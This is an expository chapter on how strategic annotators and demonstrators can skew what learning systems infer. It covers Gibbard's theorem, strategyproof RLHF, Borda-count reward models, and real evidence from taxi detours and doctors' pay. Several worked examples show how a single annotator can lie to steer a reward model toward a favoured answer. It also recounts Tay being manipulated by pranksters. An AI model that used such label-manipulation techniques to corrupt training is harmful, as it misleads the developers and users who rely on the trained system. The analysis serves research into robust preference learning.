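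A real demonstration has many counts, and the demonstrator has to find a sequence of actions that brings all the averages close to their targets. Fickinger and colleagues showed that this calculation is tractable, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Computational difficulty therefore doesn't protect feature matching, although it gives some voting rules some protection. Their algorithm chooses how often the demonstrator should take each action in each place at each step, under the constraint that people can leave a place only as often as they arrive there, and it minimises the squared distance between the resulting counts and the target. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

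An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), describes a test of such a solver on a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three kinds of feature. The strategic person valued the first two features. When the other person valued only the first feature, the strategic person did best by being honest. When the other person valued only the third, the solver found a misleading route that served the strategic person better than honesty. The solver uses the other person's route, which a contractor working alone at home would not know. But a contractor who only suspects that the others want less watering still knows in which direction to exaggerate.

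Fickinger and colleagues discuss one real case, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from conversations with users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. Tay shows that people will steer a system when they know it is learning and find the result amusing. It is weak evidence about paid annotators, who have less to gain from a prank and can lose their jobs over it.

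### Gibbard's theorem

Taking the median of the demonstrations, the middle value in order of size, would stop the third neighbour from manipulating what the robot learns. The median is 2 for both the honest demonstrations (2, 2, 5) and the manipulated ones (2, 2, 11). Showing a larger number leaves it at 2, and showing a smaller one could not bring it closer to 5.

The median works here because the neighbours disagree about a single quantity and each prefers results closer to their own ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Without a restriction of this kind, a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1978 rules out nearly every acceptable method. Under a "straightforward" rule, each participant has one strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that every such rule amounts to a lottery over rules that either allow only two possible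 outcomes or let a single person decide.

Gibbard's theorem covers not only voting but any procedure in which people's moves determine an outcome, or the odds of several outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues pointed out that learning from demonstrations is such a procedure, with each person's recorded behaviour as the move and the robot's behaviour as the outcome. The theorem therefore applies whether the engineers use feature matching, a neural network or a method not yet invented. If the robot can do more than two things and more than one person's demonstrations affect its behaviour, then for some combinations of preferences somebody's best demonstration will depend on what the others show.

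Designers can avoid the theorem's result in a few ways. They can restrict the preferences they allow for, as they do when using the median, or they can offer payments that make truthful answers worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions such payments, and a later section discusses them. Fickinger and colleagues instead make the demonstration itself matter to the person who gives it.

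### One strategic annotator among many

People can exaggerate their preferences through comparisons as well as through minutes of watering, even though an annotator can only pick A or B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. Somebody with a mild preference for A picks it perhaps 60% of the time, so an annotator who picks it every time appears to care far more.

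Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what follows from this. In their model, each of k annotators labels a fixed set of n comparisons. Each annotator has a true reward function, a weighted sum of known features of the answers, but may label as if the weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if, for every annotator i and whatever labels the others submit,

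expected value to i with truthful labels ≥ expected value to i with any other labels

The value on each side is how good the trained system's behaviour is according to the annotator's true reward function. An annotator who thinks an answer is good but labels it as bad is therefore lying, even if the label agrees with the majority.

Existing methods fail this test even with two annotators and two answers. Suppose one annotator cares only about humour and the other only about detail. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of humour and no detail. If both label honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so a method that maximises the sum picks A, and the first annotator gets 0.5. If the first annotator instead labels as if detail were as bad as humour is good, their apparent value for A drops to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B,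 so the method picks B. The first annotator's true value rises to 0.75, and the second annotator gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the worst-off annotator is open to a similar lie.

The damage can be much greater than this. In an example that replaces the symbols in their proof with round numbers, ten of eleven annotators value answer A at about 1 each and answer B at nothing. The eleventh values B at 0.01 and A at nothing. B also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as an archaic spelling. The eleventh annotator labels as if this feature were worth slightly more than 10, so the method picks B, and the true total falls from about 10 to 0.01. The lie works because nobody cares about the feature, so no honest label contradicts it. The lie also requires a method that lets one annotator's apparent reward outweigh those of ten others. Engineers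 could prevent this particular case by giving every annotator the same total weight.

No such repair is enough in general. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

1. Take any election with k voters. Treat each candidate as an answer and each voter as an annotator who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0.
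2. Let the training method pick an answer, and declare that candidate the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
3. By Gibbard's theorem, the rule must then let one voter decide, restrict the result to two candidates, or choose by lottery between rules of these types.
4. Now give every voter a different first choice but the same second choice. The shared second choice is worth almost k in total, and any other candidate is worth about 1.
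5. A voter who decides alone picks their own first choice, for a total of about 1. A rule restricted to two candidates will usually miss the shared second choice if there are many candidates that could fill that place.

For a group the size of OpenAI's original 40 contractors, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 2.5% of the best total. This limit is for the worst-case combination of preferences. Where annotators mostly agree, such a method can do far better, and if they all want the same thing, nobody has a reason to lie.

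### The pessimistic median

To get a better guarantee, Kleine Buening and colleagues restricted the problem and returned to the median. Their algorithm estimates each annotator's weights, with a margin of error, from that annotator's own labels, then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. The algorithm is "pessimistic" because it scores each possible policy by the least favourable set of medians that the margins of error allow. It then picks the policy with the best score.

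The guarantee holds only if the system can adjust every feature independently, meaning that the combinations of average features that policies can achieve form a box. The best policy then pushes each feature to one end of its range, depending only on whether the median weight is positive or negative. An annotator who likes a feature when the median is negative can't make the median positive by claiming to like the feature more, and claiming to dislike it can only hurt. If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no annotator could gain by misreporting.

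With a finite number of labels, a small incentive to lie remains, because estimation errors can flip a sign. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and κ is large when the annotator's comparisons leave some features almost untested. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many comparisons. If the annotators are honest, the loss in average welfare compared with the best policy is at most about

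√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and another measure of how well the comparisons cover the features. More annotators shrink the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term steady when the number of annotators doubles, each of them has to label four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many labels in all.

These conditions are hard to meet. The box assumption fails for a route planner, because it cannot choose miles and minutes independently on a real road map. The first term shrinks only if the median and the average of the annotators' weights converge as the group grows, as they do when opinions are spread evenly around the average. If two thirds of the annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and one third give it +5, the average is +1 and the median is −1, however many people the company hires. The median does not reflect the minority's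 much stronger preference, and this same insensitivity to extreme weights makes it hard to manipulate.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the annotators are representative of the population the system should serve. If two of three drivers pad their routes because they earn more on longer metered trips, the median driver pads too. A strategyproof method gives these drivers no reason to hide their preferences, but those preferences still reflect their interest in a higher fare.

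### Reward models as elections

Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels and fits one reward model to them, without taking medians. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer drawn at random.

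*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that an answer that wins a larger share of its comparisons must have a larger reward. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the model predicts an answer will win equals the share it actually wins, and the predicted share rises with the answer's reward. As in feature matching, training reproduces an average. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual shares to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

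Borda counts don't reflect how much a result matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information has a value of −1 for each of the 80% who don't need it and 10 for each of the other 20%, its average value is 1.2. But users prefer answers without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though everyone answered honestly.

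Voting theorists have long known that people can gain under Borda's rule by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that annotators have the same incentive. In an invented example, three annotators compare every pair among four answers, and an answer gets one point for each comparison it wins. Two annotators rank the answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The third ranks them B, A, C, D but labels as if the order were B, C, D, A. With honest labels, A would beat B by 8 points to 7, but the third annotator's false labels reduce A's score to 6, so B wins.

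| Answer | Points if all three are honest | Points with the third annotator's false labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

The third annotator has told two lies, that C is better than A and that D is better than A. Their favourite, B, now has the highest reward, and a system trained to score well will produce B. Because neither lie was about B, a reviewer who suspected the annotator of favouring B and checked the labels that involve it would find no lies.

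Many companies take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model, treating the minority's labels as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A still wins because it beats each other answer by two votes to one even after the lies. Gibbard's theorem applies to Copeland's rule too, so it is not strategyproof in general. But a lone annotator can gain from lying only if the vote on some pair is close.

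The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise, so the score of one answer constrains the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. An annotator who wants to steer a real system therefore can't rely on the arithmetic in the table. They would also have to guess what other annotators will say and care about what the finished system does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but few annotators are likely to have been told the rule.

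### Replies from 2026

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reached a more favourable result for ordinary RLHF. They treat a system's work as a long series of choices between two options and measure how these choices together affect each person. In this setting, a rule is strategyproof if it settles each choice using only which option each person prefers, and if an extra supporter never lowers an option's chance of being chosen. One such rule picks a person at random for each choice and takes the option that person prefers. They prove that ordinary RLHF has the same effect on average as picking an annotator at random and copying that annotator's label. Ordinary RLHF is therefore strategyproof if annotators always label the option they prefer, without noise.

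When labels are noisy, annotators can again gain influence by exaggerating. An annotator with a slight preference for A would honestly pick it 60% of the time, and picking it every time moves the system further toward A. This is a mild form of manipulation, because it only overstates the annotator's certainty about a preference they really have.

This result differs from the Borda example, where lying about A and C helped B, because the two make different assumptions about what happens after the reward model is trained. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system chooses between two given options with the probabilities it has learned, so the third annotator's lies would only make it choose C over A more often, which the annotator dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that further training searches for the answer with the highest reward, so lowering A's score helps the annotator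 by leaving B with the highest score. Since RLHF normally includes such a search, the Borda result is closer to how companies train chatbots, although they usually also limit how far the system may move from its starting point.

Strategyproof rules can still lose much of the achievable welfare in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that letting a randomly chosen person decide can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then computed the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (2,387 annotators). The loss was limited in all four cases because this extreme pattern did not occur, but some of the chatbot annotators ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The data contain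 no known attempts at manipulation, so they can be used to estimate how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose, but not how much lying it would prevent.

When annotators answer questions of fact, a system can check their answers against what later happens. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who report how likely it is that a road is congested, and who may exaggerate to gain influence or pay. All workers start with equal weight. After each round the platform learns the truth, for instance from sensors in the road, and adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy. Hao and Duan proved that workers then do best by reporting what they believe, and that the accuracy lost while the platform learns whom to trust grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Taking the median of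 the reports also gives workers no reason to misreport, but its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds because it never gives full weight to the most accurate worker. Over 10,000 rounds, the loss is on the order of 100 units with adjusted weights and 10,000 with the median.

This method only works for questions whose answers the platform can eventually look up. Road sensors can show whether a street was congested, but not whether a passenger would have paid two dollars more to avoid it.

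### Demonstrations with real consequences

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose doesn't need a correct answer. They call a situation "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions during the demonstration. Each person then chooses a demonstration to maximise

β × (own reward from the demonstration) + (own reward from what the robot does later)

Here β measures how much the person cares about the demonstration itself compared with the robot's later behaviour. It is unrelated to the β that measured rationality in earlier sections. When β is zero, the demonstration is only a message to the robot, and Gibbard's theorem applies in full. For a neighbour whose own lawn gets the 11 minutes of water, β is above zero, because the demonstration leaves the lawn waterlogged.

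Suppose all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M. Choosing anything other than one's favourite action costs at least one unit, multiplied by β, and the most that a lie can gain from the robot is M. If β is greater than M, lying never pays, whatever learning method the robot uses. For rewards that need not be whole numbers, the condition is

β > M / γ

where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best action and a worse one. Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward for a single action. For a demonstration with many steps, the argument needs M to cover everything the robot's whole course of action could bring, which makes the condition harder to meet.

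Smaller stakes also help. Fickinger and colleagues calculated by how much for three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. Lying can pay when the other two voters split between one's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. With β at zero, a voter therefore gains by lying if

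value of second choice > 1/3

This holds for one third of all the possible ways to divide the values. If β is 1, a voter also receives the value of whatever they vote for, and lying pays only if

2 × (value of second choice) > value of first choice + 1/3

This holds for one ninth of possible preferences. For example, a voter with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in an ordinary election to get 0.4 instead of 0.33. With real consequences, lying brings 0.8 and honesty brings 0.83. The share of real elections in which somebody would lie could be higher or lower than these fractions.

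In the grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when β exceeded about 100, which suggests that the stakes may have to be high. Total welfare then rose sharply. The earlier version of the paper expresses the condition as a number of demonstrations. If rewards go up to 1 and everyone's best option beats the second-best by more than 0.1, each person has to give more than 20 demonstrations, and live with the results, for each time the robot acts. A trained system normally acts far more often than its demonstrators did. For a person who cares about all of those later actions, the consequences of a few recorded sessions are too small to outweigh them.

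### Whose reward the remedy reveals

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have stayed polite if it had learned from people's work accounts, where abusive messages have consequences for the sender. That seems likely. But those consequences are private incentives that also lead people to flatter their managers and avoid criticising their employer's products, and a chatbot would learn to do the same.

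In the notation of the previous section, real consequences make the demonstrator act on r_D, their own reward. This is what the robot needs in the game that Fickinger and colleagues studied, because its objective is the sum of the demonstrators' rewards. When the demonstrator works for someone else, r_D equals r_B + p, so their honest behavior reflects p as well as r_B.

The metered taxi driver meets the collegial condition about as well as anyone could, because the fare is real money and a driver who never thinks about the route planner has no reason to mislead it. In the running example, the fare makes the detour worth +1 to the driver, although the passenger loses by it. A collegial mechanism records that +1 accurately. The planner then recommends the detour, because the passenger gave no demonstration and is not included in the robot's sum. Raising the fare to increase the stakes would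 make the record worse, because the driver would gain even more from the detour.

By contrast, an annotator who gets the same fee for either answer loses nothing by giving a false label unless somebody checks it, so β is close to zero. The remedy works best for people who will use the system themselves and bear the consequences of their own demonstrations, such as the neighbours with the shared gardening robot. For hired demonstrators, the employer would have to arrange consequences that match the beneficiary's gains and losses, which requires already knowing a good deal about r_B.

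## What drivers and doctors do when their pay changes

New York's taxi fares closely resemble the comparison in the worked example. Trips to Manhattan are metered from LaGuardia Airport but cost a flat $52 from John F. Kennedy Airport (JFK). The same drivers work under both fares, so comparing their routes can show how much of their behaviour depends on pay. Researchers have also varied the pay of medical students, compared how doctors treat patients who are doctors with how they treat other patients, and built software that flags suspicious taxi trips. This evidence concerns people's behaviour before any machine learns from it, but it gives an idea of how much self-interest a set of demonstrations can contain and how an engineer might detect it.

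### The same drivers under two fares

*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, by the economist Johnny Jiahao Tang, covers more than 430,000 trips that 24,506 drivers made from the two airports to midtown in 2013. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after buying it, such as a taxi ride in an unfamiliar city. On a metered trip, the driver earns 50 cents for every fifth of a mile. Drivers who don't own a taxi licence usually rent one for a fixed sum per shift, so they too keep every extra dollar. At the airports, drivers queue for passengers and must take whoever comes next, so they can't pick out people who look lost.

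For each trip, Tang looked up the route that Google Maps recommends between the same two points at the same time of day and on the same day of the week, and calculated

detour = distance driven / recommended distance − 1

| | LaGuardia (metered) | JFK (flat fare) |
|---|---|---|
| Average detour | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Trips with a detour of 10% or more | 32.4% | 8.3% |
| Trips with a detour of 30% or more | 8% | almost none |

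Because Google Maps can't account for everything that happened on the roads on a particular day, Tang also compared each trip with at least five others that went to the same small area within the same hour, and used this second measure to compare drivers. Among drivers with at least ten LaGuardia trips, the correlation between a driver's average detour in the first half of 2013 and in the second half was 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between a driver's detours from LaGuardia and from JFK was −0.02. A driver who navigates badly or likes highways should take long routes from both airports, so the lack of correlation suggests that the meter is the cause. This evidence is limited because drivers detour less from JFK, which leaves little variation there to correlate with anything.

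Drivers who take long detours are also over-represented in the data. Tang found that drivers with 100 more LaGuardia trips a year took detours about a mile longer on average, while the number of JFK trips was not related to detour length. Suppose one driver makes 150 trips with a one-mile detour on each, and another makes 50 trips with none. The average driver detours by half a mile, but a route planner learns from trips, and the average recorded trip includes a detour of three quarters of a mile.

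Drivers gain modest sums from detours, but they risk even less. An average detour of 0.42 miles earns the driver about a dollar, plus a tip. One driver in the sample averaged almost two extra miles, which Tang estimated would be worth $1,767 over a year of LaGuardia trips, or 5.2% of a median driver's income. Fewer than one taxi ride in 100,000 led to a penalty for an unreasonable route, the largest possible fine was $150, and passengers did not tip less after a detour.

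### Whether the longer routes saved time

A longer route can help the passenger if it avoids traffic. Tang compared trips to the same area at similar times and found that each extra mile came with 0.38 minutes (about 23 seconds) of extra travel time, so the detours did not save time on average. The added time is less than the full minute a mile takes at 60 miles an hour, so the longer routes probably ran on faster roads. They hurt passengers more through higher fares than through lost time.

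Predictability doesn't seem to explain why drivers chose slower roads. Travel times varied slightly more on trips with more than a mile of detour than on trips close to the recommended distance, with standard deviations of 8.03 and 7.34 minutes. Honest mistakes about the best route don't explain the pattern well either. On metered trips from a residential area just outside LaGuardia, where passengers are more likely to know the roads, drivers took significantly shorter detours. The meter and most of the roads are the same in that comparison, and the main difference is the passenger.

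Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2019), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, found more mixed results when they compared three routes between midtown and LaGuardia, matching taxis that made the same journey within half an hour of each other. The Queensboro Bridge has no toll and is usually the shortest route. The Midtown Tunnel and the route along FDR Drive have the same toll, and the FDR route is generally the longest. The tunnel took 10% less time than the bridge. The FDR route took 6% less time than the bridge but 5% more than the tunnel.

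A driver who takes FDR Drive can therefore truthfully say that it is faster than the bridge, even though the tunnel would have been shorter and faster for the same toll. A learner that compared the driver's choice only with the shortest route would conclude that the driver was saving the passenger time.

In the same study, the drivers with the most trips on this route took the most detours. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that drivers detoured knowingly. That may be true, but it doesn't show that drivers learn to detour. Tang followed individual drivers over the year and found that their habits did not change with experience, even among new drivers. It seems more likely that drivers who detour go to LaGuardia more often.

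### Passengers who don't know the way

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) varied what taxi passengers in Athens appeared to know, while the fare rules stayed the same. They sent three men from the same taxi stand to the same destination, one or two minutes apart, each with a hidden GPS logger. One named the destination in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either. The researchers estimated that a minute on a detour earned the driver €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute in a traffic jam.

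*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) summarises the results of 348 taxi rides. Detours were about twice as long for the two passengers who said they didn't know the city, whether they spoke Greek or English. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the English speakers for the distance driven, compared with about 5% of the Greek speakers. Most drivers gave honest service. An early analysis of 174 rides had suggested that drivers cheated passengers in suits more than those with backpacks, but the published *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013) found no effect of apparent income.

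All three passengers paid the same price per kilometre, but they differed in how likely they were to notice a detour. The driver's private incentive to take one therefore depends on the passenger as well as the meter. A planner trained mostly on tourists' trips would learn longer routes than one trained on residents' trips, and nothing in the data would explain the difference, because a GPS trace doesn't record who the passenger was.

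In a second experiment, described in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) had every passenger claim to be a stranger and ask for a receipt. Half of them added that their employer would reimburse the fare. According to LSE Business Review's *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (2017), which reports on 400 rides, drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20% of the others. The average price rose by 6.7%, but the detours did not get longer, probably because reimbursement covers an inflated bill but not the time lost on a detour. GPS traces of these rides would therefore not show how the drivers responded to their private incentive.

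### Drivers whose passengers can check the route

Uber drivers in New York also earned more on longer routes, at $1.75 a mile and $0.35 a minute before commission. But their passengers could follow the route on a phone, rate the driver and ask for a refund in the app. In the first half of 2016, passengers rated 73.5% of trips on UberX, the company's standard service. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, while taxi passengers complained about one trip in 6,356.

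To see whether this mattered, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi paired taxi and Uber trips that started within 15 minutes of each other on the same street, at the same intersection and in the same direction, and whose destinations were equally close together. At airports they also matched the terminal. Since the best route is the same for both drivers in a pair, the method works without anyone knowing what that route is. The final sample had 90,431 pairs. As a baseline they used short trips within Manhattan, where a detour wastes time that the driver could spend on the next passenger. On those trips, taxis and Uber cars drove almost the same distances.

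Relative to that baseline, taxis drove 8% farther than Uber cars on metered airport trips. The gap was 7% for local passengers and 8.9% for passengers from out of town. On trips between JFK and Manhattan, where the taxi fare was flat but Uber's was not, the gap was less than 1%. If Uber drivers had better navigation, the gap should have appeared on the JFK trips too. If Uber drivers had padded their own metered trips from JFK, the taxis' routes would have been shorter than theirs.

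Monitoring did not remove the incentive entirely. Uber raises its fares when demand is high, and in this sample the surcharge multiplied them by 1.54 on average. During those periods, the gap between taxis and Uber cars on metered airport trips shrank by 1.6 percentage points, which suggests Uber drivers lengthened their routes slightly when each mile earned more.

Liu and colleagues partly tested whether honest drivers prefer to work for Uber by studying 1,999 people who drove taxis in 2013 and Uber cars in 2016. On metered airport trips, these people took longer routes than Uber drivers when they drove taxis. By 2016, when they drove for Uber, taxi drivers' routes were 5.4% longer than theirs, relative to the Manhattan baseline. The job therefore seems to matter a good deal, although these people chose to switch and also gained Uber's navigation. Uber supplied the data and employed one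 of the study's authors.

Uber traces are probably better demonstrations than taxi traces for distance, but not necessarily for speed. New York taxi drivers earn nothing for time when traffic is moving, while Uber pays its drivers by the minute. In the matched pairs, taxis drove 3% farther on average but took 5% less time. A model that learned driving speed from either group would also learn the effect of that group's pay.

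### Medical students who earn more by prescribing more

Hospitals seldom change doctors' pay in a way that allows such a clean comparison. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024) reports an experiment that did, with 120 medical students in China. Each student read 20 patient descriptions from the national licensing exam and prescribed one or two of five medicines for each patient, knowing that only one was right. The researchers counted every double prescription as overtreatment.

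A donation to a charity for children with cancer represented the patient's welfare. It was 8 yuan for the right medicine alone, 6 for the right one plus a wrong one, 2 for a single wrong one and nothing for two wrong ones. One group of 40 students earned a flat 3 yuan per case. Another earned 2 yuan for one medicine and 4 for two, whether or not the medicines were right. The third group earned three quarters of the patient's amount, so the choice that was best for the patient also paid the student the most.

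| | Flat pay | Pay per medicine | Pay aligned with patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed two medicines | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| Prescribed only the right medicine | 41.1% | 24.3% | 48.3% |
| Right medicine included | 56.3% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Average value to patient, in yuan | 4.89 | 4.87 | 5.45 |
| Prescribed two after seeing AI advice | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |

Pay per medicine more than doubled the overtreatment rate, which was 58.1% in the group paid that way and about 25% in the other two. A student who cared only about money would have prescribed two medicines every time, so many students must have held back for other reasons. Wang and colleagues attribute 57% of overtreatment to money and 43% to other causes, based on a rough calculation that divides the 33-point difference between the groups by 58.1. The split therefore describes only the group that could earn more by overtreating.

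The other 43% may include good decisions. Let p be the chance that the student's first choice is right and q the chance that the second is. The patient's expected payoff is 2 + 6p yuan with the first medicine alone and 6p + 6q with both, so adding the second helps the patient on average whenever q is more than one third. Patients did about as well under pay per medicine as under flat pay, partly because students who added a second medicine to earn more included the right one more often. If each wrong medicine had cost the patient 4 yuan instead of 2, the same choices would have left patients worse off under pay per medicine, with 3.06 yuan against 3.53. A learner that judged the students only by how their patients did could have missed a strong private incentive.

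After each choice, the students saw a recommendation from ChatGPT, which was right about 74% of the time, and could choose again. Overtreatment fell in all three groups, but the gap in overtreatment between the pay-per-medicine and aligned-pay groups barely changed, from 32 points to 33. Better information reduced the overtreatment that came from doubt but not the part that came from pay, as one would expect if the two causes are separate. The participants were students answering exam questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about practising doctors.

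As in the worked example, changing the pay reveals only the motives that respond to it. New York passengers pay tolls on top of both metered and flat fares, so a driver may use a toll tunnel to finish sooner under either fare. Comparing the two airports would not detect this. Some doctors order unnecessary treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they have the same reason to do so on a salary. How careful people are can also change with their pay. Students with flat pay picked only the right medicine less often than those with aligned pay, perhaps because they earned nothing extra for accuracy.

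### When the patient is a doctor

Wang and colleagues open their paper by quoting the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who suggests asking doctors what they would do in the patient's place. An engineer could similarly compare the choices experts make for themselves with those they make for others. For doctors, the closest evidence comes from the medical care they receive as patients.

In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi studied births in California and Texas. Mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely than comparable mothers to have a caesarean section, which usually brings in more money than a vaginal birth when insurers pay a fee for each service. About a quarter of the difference arose because the two groups went to different providers. The study also covered California hospitals that belong to health maintenance organisations, insurers that hire their own doctors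 and try to contain costs, where caesareans are less profitable. These financial incentives affected how other mothers were treated but had little effect on mothers who were doctors. These mothers also had better health outcomes, so they were probably not missing operations they needed.

This design combines a change in pay with a change in the patient, which makes it more convincing than either change alone. But it does not quite compare doctors' choices for themselves with their choices for others, because another doctor treats the mother and earns the fee. Johnson told Texas Public Radio (2013) that a patient with medical knowledge can push back when an obstetrician departs from the best treatment. In that respect, the patient is like the Athens passenger who knows the way.

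Studies disagree about whether doctors get the same care as other patients. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Differences in health between the groups might explain some of that gap. CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, reported research finding that doctors get nearly the same care as everyone else. Among those who gave birth, 29% of doctors had a caesarean, compared with 31% of other patients. Before low-risk surgery, 35% of each group had tests that bring little benefit, such as a chest X-ray before an eye operation.

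The two studies' caesarean results are closer than they seem. A drop from 31% to 29% is a relative difference of about 6%, and Johnson and Rehavi's 10% falls to about 7.5% without the effect of different providers. The unnecessary tests are a bigger problem for this method. Both groups were tested at the same rate, so a learner that looked only for a gap would infer no private incentive. But the treating doctors might have had the same financial reason to test everybody, or the tests might have been an unquestioned hospital routine. The comparison can't reveal a distortion that also affects the care experts receive.

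It can also indicate a private incentive where there is none, because what experts want for themselves may differ from what the beneficiary wants. For example, a tired taxi driver on the way home may be in more of a hurry than a tourist.

### Flagging suspicious trips

Both of these methods need a second set of choices to compare with the first. Anomaly detection works on a single set by looking for actions that seem out of place. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Eliminate Detour Behaviors in E-hailing?*, built a detector for the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi Chuxing, using trips in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen in December 2018. It compares each finished trip with the route that the map service recommended at the start. For Beijing, the fitted formula is

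log-odds of a detour = −8.9 + 41.5 × (extra distance) + 28.6 × (extra time)

Extra distance and extra time are fractions of the recommended amounts, so a trip 10% over the recommended distance has an extra distance of 0.1. A trip that takes the recommended time counts as a detour if its distance is more than about 21% over the recommended distance. If distance and time are over by the same proportion, the limit is about 13%.

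In all four cities, the detector's AUC was above 0.98 on finished trips. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen detour scores higher than a randomly chosen normal trip, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector caught more than 90% of detours while wrongly flagging 10% of normal trips. But if one trip in a hundred is a detour, then among 10,000 trips it would catch about 90 of the 100 detours and also flag 990 normal trips. Removing every flagged trip from a training set would then mostly discard normal trips.

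The labels are a more serious limitation. They came from passengers' feedback and from DiDi's customer service staff, who checked the routes by hand. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that passengers do not notice many of these frauds. In Athens, the passengers who knew least had the longest detours, and such passengers are also less likely to complain. A padded trip that nobody reported could enter the data as normal, and the detector would learn to accept similar trips. The staff probably also judged trips by much the same information that the detector uses, which is how far the route departed from a sensible one. The AUC of 0.98 therefore measures how well the formula reproduces the staff's verdicts more than how much padding it finds.

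Most of the New York detours were also too small for a formula like this to detect. The average LaGuardia detour is 5.6% longer than the recommended route and arrives on time. The Beijing formula gives such a trip about a 0.1% probability of being a detour, and only about 1% if the trip is 10% longer than recommended. DiDi could lower the threshold, but it would then flag more drivers who had avoided a closed road.

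Older detectors also treat a detour as normal if most drivers take it, because they compare each trip with other trips. Comparing trips with the recommended route avoids part of this problem. But Tian and colleagues estimate travel times from earlier taxi trips, so any slow driving that is common among the drivers becomes part of the standard.

The detector can also run during a trip. It adds the distance already driven to the distance remaining on the best route, and warns the driver when the total looks too high. In the first half of a trip, when most detours seem to happen, the AUC was below 0.8 and many warnings were wrong. The AUC rose above 0.9 only near the end, when it was too late for the driver to take the shorter road. These early errors matter less for cleaning training data, because those trips are already over.

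Tian and colleagues also found that the share of trips with detours was highest between two and five in the morning, when DiDi's rates are high and other passengers are scarce. Based on their figures for Beijing, a minute of extra driving earned the driver about 1.84 yuan after fuel at night and 0.83 yuan in the afternoon, before subtracting what the driver could have earned from another passenger. Across the hours of the day, the profit from a detour explained between 76% and 81% of the variation in how often drivers took one. This fits the New York evidence but is weaker support for the effect of pay, because passengers at three in the morning may also be too sleepy to notice a detour. Tian and colleagues recommend a higher base fare and a lower rate per kilometre, set so that the average trip costs the same.

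## Policies trained on the records of paid professionals

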